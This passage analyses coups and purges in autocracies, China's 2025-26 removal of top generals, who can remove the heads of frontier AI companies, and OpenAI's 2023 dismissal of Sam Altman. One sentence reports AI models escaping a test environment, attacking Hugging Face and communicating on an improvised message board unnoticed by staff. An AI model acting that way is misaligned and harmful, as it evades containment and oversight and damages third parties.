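In Sudduth's model, unlike Svolik's, everyone can see what the ruler is doing. Sudduth points out that rulers often purge in public, as North Korea's Kim Jong-un did when he dismissed his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, in front of a party meeting in 2013. Svolik's ruler needs secrecy because his allies only become weaker, so they would have no reason to wait if they saw what he was doing. In Sudduth's model they wait because they expect to regain their strength. The two accounts can describe different stages of the same reign. Saddam strengthened his position through appointments whose purpose was easy to miss, and he purged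 in front of a camera once it was secure.

Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, using news reports to find purges of people with access to armed force. A dismissal or demotion counted as a purge if the target was a potential rival, a critic of the ruler's policies or a suspected plotter, but not if the reason was incompetence. Rulers carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in the data. In 303 of those years, the victims included people who were not purged solely for their ties to the previous government.

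Sudduth treated allies as weak in the period after a successful coup, reasoning that the coup shows that many armed people support the new leader and so discourages challenges for a while. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were indeed more likely than others to purge in their first six years or so, even though some of the victims had helped them take power. Leaders who had arrived by other means were least likely to purge when they were new, which was when their risk of a coup was highest.

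Gaafar Nimeiry of Sudan belongs to the first group. After seizing power in 1969, he dismissed three of the officers who had helped him do it. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, tried to overthrow him, but other officers stayed loyal and Nimeiry had al-Atta shot. Sudduth's dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, adds that failed coups can give the ruler such an opening. Its abstract counts 110 countries but gives the same number of leaders and the same dates.

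A more general test compared each leader's estimated risk of a coup with the usual level in his country. Rulers were more likely to purge when the risk was below that level, and they then tended to remove higher-ranking officers. This is evidence against the common view that purges are mainly a response to danger. But the risk is estimated from things like the economy, the military budget and how the leader took power, so it can miss a plot that only the ruler knows about. He may sometimes purge out of fear when his estimated risk is low. Researchers also have to rely on reporters to work out why an officer lost his job.

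*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) found that rulers are more likely to purge the first generation of a regime's elite. These people negotiated their posts from a position of strength and have useful connections to one another and to people below them. They are therefore the allies best able to hold the ruler to the power-sharing bargain, which gives him a reason to get rid of them first.

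### Trading coups for civil wars

Philip Roessler, who studied ethnic politics in Africa, argues that a ruler who excludes a rival ethnic group from the government lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. Members of the group can no longer use government troops or offices against him. But they have lost their share of power, and the government has lost the local leaders who could have warned it about a rebellion or talked people out of joining.

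Rulers may accept a higher risk of rebellion in exchange for a lower risk of a coup because rebellions are often less likely to succeed. In 1998 President João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau dismissed his military chief of staff, Ansumane Mané. Mané and much of the army rebelled, and Vieira lost power after 11 months of intermittent war. South Sudan's president, Salva Kiir, dismissed his vice-president, Riek Machar, in July 2013, and by the end of that year soldiers loyal to the two men were fighting a civil war. Their movement had come to power through rebellion, but Machar had broken away and fought against it during the 1990s.

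Suppose a ruler is deciding whether to exclude a group from power. Power is worth 1, or 0.8 after a fight, and the group will always rebel if excluded because it doesn't trust the ruler's promises.

| The group's chance of winning a rebellion if excluded | Its chance of winning a coup if included | Ruler's expected payoff from excluding it | Ruler's payoff from sharing power | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
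| 20% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.60 | Exclude |
| 40% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.60 | Share |

If the ruler shares power, he has to give the group as much as it could expect from a coup, which is half of 0.8, or 0.40. He keeps the remaining 0.60 in both rows. If he excludes a weak group, he has an 80% chance of winning the war, so he expects 0.64. Against a stronger group he expects only 0.48, so sharing is better. The groups most able to start a war may therefore be the ones that get cabinet posts.

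Power-sharing lasts only if the ruler's own group is strong too. Otherwise the ruler's partners will be tempted to take everything once they are inside the government. Roessler and Ohls found that stable power-sharing in weak African states depended on each group being able to fight its way back to power if the other shut it out.

Purging individual officers may have a different effect. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing high-ranking officers can deter later unrest by showing opponents that the regime can identify and remove powerful enemies. This is compatible with Roessler's argument, because a dismissed general with no following outside the army has nobody to lead into a rebellion, whereas a leader whose whole ethnic group loses power with him may have the support of a region.

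### The removal of China's top generals

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. In 2022 it had six other members, all senior officers, and by autumn 2026 only one of them was left. Defence minister Li Shangfu lost his seat in 2023. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had run its political department. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli.

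Zhang and Liu lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August, leaving Xi and one other active member, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Three weeks later the party expelled them from its ranks and the military for "serious discipline and law violations", according to the official notice, China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

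The party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at a meeting that ended on 29 October. Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) put the number of military figures at 16, while Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counted 33 party expulsions in all. Zhang Shengmin, the one general still on the commission, joined the Politburo at the same meeting. He also helps to run the commission's discipline inspection body (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026). Wright (2026), in *China's Military Purges Accelerate*, says he led the purges, citing *New York Times* reporting.

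Xi's ability to remove his most senior officers, apparently without resistance, suggests that China is now an established autocracy. The purges also fit Sudduth's finding that rulers purge higher-ranking officers when the risk of a coup is low. By the time the investigation of Zhang Youxia became public, Xi had been in power for 13 years, had removed the term limit on the presidency, and had replaced many commanders. Roessler's trade-off seems less relevant here, since the generals did not lead an excluded ethnic group or a region that might rebel on their behalf.

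It is less clear why the officers on the commission didn't protect one another. They had seen Li fall, and then He and Miao. Each may have hoped that someone else would object. Or they may have belonged to rival factions, and some could have welcomed the earlier removals. Research on the "old guard", described by The World (2022), gives another possible reason. Established figures with their own networks helped restrain China's leaders after Mao, but they needed trust and coordination to do it. Both would be harder to maintain when any colleague might be helping investigators.

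The case also raises doubts about how long the bonds of a revolution last. China's Communist Party won power through a rebellion in which the fathers of Xi and Zhang Youxia served together. Outsiders had long regarded Zhang as one of Xi's closest military allies, but neither that relationship nor the family ties saved his career.

The purges have left gaps in the command. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts. An officer waiting for Xi to confirm him has a strong reason to show loyalty. He may also lack the experience or authority to run a large operation, a weakness the guardianship dilemma would predict.

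This evidence doesn't establish Xi's motive. State media said the cases against Zhang Youxia and Liu involved "exceptionally large sums of money" (CNA, *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party*, 2026), and the allegations also included disloyalty (Ruberry, *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, 2026). Both charges could be true. A ruler can also tolerate corruption for years and punish it only when he wants someone gone. Baturo and Olar warn against reading a strategy into every change of personnel, because autocrats also move people around for mundane reasons (*Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, 2026). Removing five of six senior officers goes well beyond routine management, but the charges alone can't show whether Xi feared a plot, wanted a more capable army or was clearing the way for a fourth term as party leader in 2027.

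Outsiders don't have a reliable list of who commands what. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that observers identified new regional commanders at a November meeting in Beijing from their insignia and where they sat. Observers have no similar way to learn whether those commanders trust one another, or whether any purged general ever discussed removing Xi. A secure ruler might have dismissed the same men as a frightened one, and the lack of visible resistance could mean that nobody planned any or that the security services stopped it early.

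## Who can remove the head of an AI company, and how that differs from a coup

The generals Xi removed had no independent court to appeal to and no rival army to join. An executive who loses a power struggle at an AI company can usually sue, and can almost always find work at a competitor. But the chief executive of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, cannot train those models alone. Like an autocrat, the chief executive depends on people who might one day prefer a different leader.

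### Who the allies are

If the chief executive is the ruler, the allies are the people whose help the company can't easily replace.

| Ally | What the chief executive needs from them | What they can do in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Cofounders | Votes and standing with the staff | Vote against the chief executive, or leave and start a rival |
| Directors | Legal authority for major decisions | Dismiss the chief executive |
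| Executives and key researchers | Skills and knowledge of the models | Resign, alone or together |
| Investors | Money | Refuse more funding, vote their shares or sue |
| Suppliers of computing power | Chips and data centres | Hold back new supplies, or back a competitor |

One firm can have several of these roles. Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and offers to help finance the payments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares the day after the company went public in November 2026. Google, another supplier, bought about $10 billion. But Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so a partner who wanted a new chief executive would have to apply pressure through financing and the supply of chips.

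A chief executive's allies get shares and salaries in return for their support. They also expect a say in which research gets computing time, when a model is safe to release and who reports to whom. Contracts set out the terms for the shares, but much of the rest is an informal understanding between colleagues. The chief executive can go back on that understanding a little at a time, as the ruler does in Svolik's model.

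Removal means that the directors dismiss the chief executive, or that the chief executive resigns because the directors are about to do so. The nearest equivalent of a palace coup is a dismissal that leaves the owners and most of the managers in place. A hostile takeover, which brings in new owners as well, is more like a regime-change coup. Dismissing the head of an AI division would be closer to a purge, because the head of a division has a superior. This would be the case if Alphabet, Google's parent company, dismissed Demis Hassabis from Google DeepMind.

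### What courts change

The state can enforce a company's promises, but nobody can enforce an autocrat's. An engineer whose employer withholds shares she has earned can sue. She doesn't have to join others with the same grievance to bring down the leader, as the captains in Myerson's model do.

Courts can even decide who is in charge of a company. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder, a director, or any officer whose position is disputed ask a judge whether an appointment or removal was valid. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Bourguiba had no court in which to challenge his removal when Ben Ali's doctors found him unfit for office.

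Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act carefully and loyally on behalf of the organisation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the directors of its controlling nonprofit must act for the nonprofit's mission and its public beneficiaries. On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Disputes under the agreement go to a court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original restructuring plan, concludes in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that state attorneys general could in principle step in if the nonprofit failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission.

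Courts can enforce only fairly definite obligations, so a promise to treat a cofounder as an equal is hard to sue over. Judges also rarely overrule directors on questions of business judgement. Lawsuits are slow, too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reversed the decision four days later, before any court could have settled much.

Companies can also make it harder for shareholders to take a dispute to court. In June 2026, as SpaceX prepared to go public, the Council of Institutional Investors, an investors' association, wrote to the company and drew attention to its reincorporation in Texas and to a bylaw on arbitration and on where shareholders could bring claims (CII 2026). Arbitration sends a dispute to private arbitrators instead of a court. Meng and her coauthors argue that the commitment problem is milder below the level of a sovereign state. That applies to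 companies too, but how much milder the problem is depends on arrangements like these.

### What the losers stand to lose

Dismissing a chief executive is part of a board's job. Directors who try and fail may lose their seats and some of their reputation, but they aren't executed. Boix and Svolik's threshold for deserting a ruler, ρ*(r + b), rises with the punishment for failure, r, and the pay for loyalty, b. At companies r is very small, which should make rebellion easier.

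Executives' pay, b, can be very large, however. Suppose a rebellion needs half of the allies. A minister who faces a punishment of 1.5 and earns 0.5 will hold out for an offer of 1, and so will an executive who faces a punishment of only 0.1 but earns 1.9. High pay could make people as reluctant to rebel as fear does.

The comparison isn't exact, because a minister in the model loses his income when the ruler falls, whereas an employee keeps the shares she has already earned. She cares whether a change of leader would make them worth less. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, she can see within minutes how investors react. Everyone else sees the same share price, which may help them settle on a side, but a general deciding whether to join a coup has no such figure to look at.

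Losing also matters less to people who can start again elsewhere. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. According to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's leadership, all seven of its cofounders left OpenAI in 2020. A researcher who can raise billions of dollars for a new company may do better by leaving than by winning the argument, whereas a defeated rebel in an autocracy may have no option but exile.

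The freedom to leave makes some removals unnecessary, because a dissatisfied ally can quit instead. It also weakens the threat of dismissal, because a chief executive can leave and take employees along. Armies and tax offices remain in place when a president is removed, but much of an AI company's value is in what its staff know, which the company can lose when they leave.

### What carries over from autocracies

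Hidden information is a problem both in autocracies and at AI companies. Company directors usually work part-time and learn about the company largely from the managers they are supposed to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As early as May, a team at OpenAI had noticed AI agents communicating on an improvised message board but had not understood what it meant. Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit had heard about the company's earlier containment failures, and found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

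The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said there had been no pushback. Managers who accept a delay might well resist the dismissal of the company's head, which is a much more drastic step.

Removing the head of an AI company also takes coordination, as a coup does. Directors can have the votes and still lose if everyone else refuses to go along, like the Presidium members who turned on Khrushchev in 1957. Formal removal power, the legal right to dismiss the leader, is therefore different from the ability to make a dismissal last.

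### Who holds formal removal power

At the end of 2026, the formal powers at five leading developers looked like this:

| Company | Who can dismiss the leader | Who controls that decision in turn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The directors of the commercial company | The nonprofit foundation's board appoints all of them and can remove them |
| Anthropic | Its directors | A trust elects four of the seven, and the founders control the election of the other three |
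| SpaceX, including xAI | Holders of a majority of the Class B votes | Elon Musk, who owns most of those shares |
| Meta | Its directors | Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the shareholder votes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's directors, whom its two founders can outvote everyone else to elect |

**OpenAI** has two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure* it "can replace directors at any time". The Foundation has no shareholders who could vote out its own directors.

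OpenAI Group's shareholders can also remove company directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If votes match those stakes, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to agree to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes.

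The two boards have nearly the same members. OpenAI's announcements up to September 2026 name 11 Foundation directors, including Altman, and nine of them also vote on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who, according to the OpenAI Foundation, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. If nobody has left and a simple majority is enough, five of the nine could dismiss Altman. If the company's board refused, six of the 11 Foundation directors could replace its members. But at least four of those six would also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation's board is not much of a check on it.

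The directors may be legally free to dismiss the chief executive but have no wish to do so. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's board members as largely deferring to Altman. A legal scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), who thinks the directors of 2023 harmed both investors and the mission, argues that their successors are no more constrained. OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to losing its sole right to appoint directors.

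**Anthropic** divides the power between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. That majority is four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

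Suppose the trustees wanted to remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its founders. They couldn't dismiss him themselves, because the trust has no authority over day-to-day management, according to the filing cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would need a majority of the board. If the three directors elected by the founders supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him.

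One of those four seats belongs to the trust's "designated" director. When the trust picks that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The committee's members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister (Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). So in a close fight, Anthropic's employees could decide who casts the deciding vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

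The trust's position is weaker still when one of its seats is empty. In October 2026 only three of its four board seats were filled, so the board could have split three to three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the listing gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. It is unclear whether that rule survived the listing, or whether a court would let a chief executive use it to keep his own job.

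The founders' power comes from a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and in elections for the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, they own roughly a tenth of the company by the article's figures.

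A majority of Anthropic's seven founders must agree on how to vote the special share. If they can't, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Four founders could refuse to re-elect Dario Amodei as a director, although dismissing him as chief executive would still be up to the board. This makes the founders look more like a ruling coalition than a ruler and his subordinates. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

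**SpaceX**, which absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, has almost no formal check on him. When it filed to go public in May 2026, Musk held 93.6% of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026). He can be removed as chief executive, chairman or director only if a majority of the Class B votes approve, according to a clause quoted in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). Public pension funds objected that, "as a mathematical matter", nobody could fire Musk unless he voted against himself (Fortune (2026)).

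Musk had asked for less control at his car company, Tesla. In early 2024 he posted that he wanted about 25% of its votes, "not so much that I can't be overturned" (quoted in Westfield's *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX*, 2026). At SpaceX, he is in the position of Svolik's established autocrat. Unless he dies or agrees to leave, removing him would probably take a court order barring him from running a public company.

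**Meta and Alphabet** have a milder version of the same arrangement. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has around 60% of its votes. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that boards in such companies usually keep the formal right to dismiss the chief executive. But Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace any directors who tried. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held slightly more than half of its votes between them, but neither runs the company day to day. Hassabis can therefore lose his job through an ordinary management decision. Neither founder needs to start that decision, but together they could reverse it by changing the board.

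Founders got this control openly, unlike rulers who accumulate power in small, deniable steps. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special votes before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, and people who bought shares afterwards could pay less if they disliked the terms. Such terms are becoming more common. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That doesn't prove that founders run companies better when they are hard to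 remove, because founders of the most promising companies are also best placed to demand extra votes.

### How often founders and chief executives lose their jobs

Most founders have much less protection. *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), by Noam Wasserman, covers 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led them to a stock market listing. Four out of five of those who stepped down did so under pressure, usually from investors, and most were shocked.

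In a study of 202 internet companies, Wasserman (2003) found that founders were more likely to lose the top job after finishing the product or raising a new round of money. Like Myerson's captains, these founders had delivered their side of the bargain first. A founder is hardest to replace before the product works, and each round of funding tends to give investors more votes and board seats.

Investors don't always have to force a founder out. Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri (2002) studied start-ups in Silicon Valley and found that those with venture capital were more likely to bring in an outside chief executive, and did so sooner. Some of these founders left after a fight, and others agreed to the change. Michael Ewens and Matt Marx (2018) found that companies that replaced their founders performed worse on average, but this may be because investors intervene mainly in companies that are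 already in trouble. To account for this, they used changes in state laws that made outside executives easier or harder to hire, and concluded that replacement improved performance.

Boards of large companies are far more reluctant to fire a chief executive. According to Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), boards fired about 2% of chief executives at large American companies each year. Taylor's model matched that rate only when directors acted as though a dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million. Most of that amount reflected how entrenched chief executives were, which could include directors' personal reluctance to fire them, rather than a real cost to shareholders.

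Autocrats seem to be deposed in coups more often than boards fire chief executives, even though a coup is illegal and can be fatal for the plotters. If about half of the coup attempts in Kim and Sudduth's data failed, as in other datasets, roughly four in every 100 years of autocratic rule saw a successful coup, twice the rate of firings by boards. The low personal risk for directors evidently isn't enough to make them remove a leader. Many directors also have little to gain from a change, whereas a coup's leader may gain control of a country.

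The 2% figure is probably too low because companies often describe a forced exit as a retirement or a decision to pursue other interests. Counts of forced exits from dictatorships may be too low for the same reason. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen (2021) estimated that between 38% and 55% of all chief executive departures would not have happened if the company had performed well, a method that avoided guessing whether each announcement was true.

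Boards also seem to blame chief executives for industry downturns they can't control. Jenter and Fadi Kanaan (2015) collected 3,365 changes of chief executive from 1993 to 2009 and compared dismissals with how each company's industry was doing. A fall from the top tenth of industry performance to the bottom tenth doubled the chance of a dismissal. Allies in Boix and Svolik's model make the same kind of mistake when they rebel over a crisis that the ruler didn't cause.

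None of these samples closely resembles a frontier AI developer. Wasserman's founders lost votes with each funding round, whereas Musk, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders secured theirs before investors could push them out. The boards of Taylor's companies could dismiss a chief executive without much fear that the researchers would leave too.

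## How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and lost

A majority of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, which it had the legal power to do. Within five days, about nine in ten employees had threatened to leave, Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

Much of the best evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, a cofounder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, claimed that they had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, his lawyers used the dismissal to attack Altman's honesty, so most of the main participants had to describe it under oath.

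These witnesses had interests of their own. Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, put his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In pretrial questioning in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, now run their own AI companies. Altman was defending his job, because Musk had asked the court to remove him.

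### A year of complaints

A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI in 2023, and neither investors nor staff had a vote on who led it. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that this structure was meant to resist investor pressure, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed.

Murati complained to Altman in writing more than a year before the dismissal. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a document of 30 September 2022 in which she wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was causing chaos. She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly so she didn't have to hear them from others. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman thought it didn't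 matter how the company made it. She later testified that her concerns were entirely about management.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later without telling its board first. Sutskever was thinking about removing Altman by then or soon afterwards. He said in his deposition that he had considered it for at least a year but hadn't planned it, because it wasn't feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

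Several directors then left in quick succession, leaving a board of six. Altman and Brockman would oppose a dismissal, but Sutskever could now form a majority with the three independent directors: McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora.

Sutskever was an unlikely ally for Toner and McCauley, with whom he had little contact. In October 2023 Toner published an article that he remembered as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for its competitor Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea.

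### The secret memo

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever then spoke to all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against one another. Sutskever said he thought the board should dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

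Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he feared a leak. Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't sent it to Altman. Sutskever replied that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati, as did some of the most damaging claims. Sutskever alleged in the memo that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of its top job for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. He hadn't questioned the people named in the memo himself because, he said, "it didn't occur to me".

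On 16 November all four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day in a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board. A few weeks later Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and help it achieve its mission (interview summarised in Fortune, 2023).

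### Five days in November

The dismissal met resistance at once. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Other executives and well-known people in the industry publicly backed Altman, and hundreds of employees joined an online campaign for his return.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a competitor. Sutskever recalled Toner telling the others about the proposal, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but he didn't know which side had contacted the other first. The directors held a short call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical difficulties, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive",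 and Toner as the most supportive. He gave this account from memory nearly two years later.

At another meeting, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. A nonprofit founded to benefit humanity might, in principle, do more good by closing than by continuing under the wrong leader. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

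By then Murati was working to bring Altman back. As interim chief executive she rehired him, and the directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours from Sunday evening to Monday morning. At about 2.30 a.m. he asked whether things looked good or bad, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." He said he was still willing to walk away if that would help.

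Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff to work under Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Field puts the number above 750. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. Early on Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign".

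The directors relented later that week, and Altman returned as chief executive under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat.

### Altman's side of the story

Altman testified that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and took him completely by surprise. He said he had poured the last years of his life into OpenAI and "was watching it about to be destroyed." The directors gave him little justification beyond saying he had been less than open with them, according to Quartz (2026).

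Altman denied that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed the dispute on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of their testimony but disagreed with it.

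Altman said he was at first too angry and hurt to want to go back, but changed his mind because he loved the mission and what the company had built. In his testimony, as reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), he compared returning to running into a burning building to save it. One of his conditions was that the old directors be replaced by a "stable" board that "would work with me".

The two executives who supplied the case against Altman agree with him that the board handled his removal badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about their reasons. The staff made the same complaint in their letter.

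A more careful board would have interviewed the people named in the memo and asked Altman to respond to it. But if Sutskever was right about how Altman would react, asking him would have ended the attempt to remove him. The directors therefore heard only one side before acting. Their haste doesn't show that the accusations were false, and Altman's explanation that there was a misunderstanding has to explain why two directors and two of his most senior colleagues made similar complaints.

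### How the trial ended

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) adds that they also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped the two men do so. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

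The court therefore did not decide whether Altman misled the directors in 2023 or whether they were right to dismiss him. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled those questions, since the case was about what OpenAI owed to its donors and its mission. The trial did produce sworn testimony, along with texts and memos that would otherwise have stayed private.

### What the directors weren't told

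The directors' main complaint was about their ability to monitor Altman. McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner described a pattern that included problems with Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and his manipulation of the board's processes.

Their best-known example is the release of ChatGPT. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting a Business Insider report on the same deposition, gives a different version, in which she first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Altman didn't tell her in either version. She said this didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things".

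Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, said the whole board had objected to its release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

OpenAI's directors had to decide whether Altman had left them uninformed through carelessness or on purpose, much as the allies in Boix and Svolik's model can't tell a bad year from a broken promise. The release of ChatGPT fits either explanation. A chief executive might not mention a product to the board because he thinks of it as a minor experiment, or because he wants to avoid the board's questions. Toner took the omission as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

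Murati also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati said his statement didn't match what OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, told her, and that she made sure the model went through the safety review.

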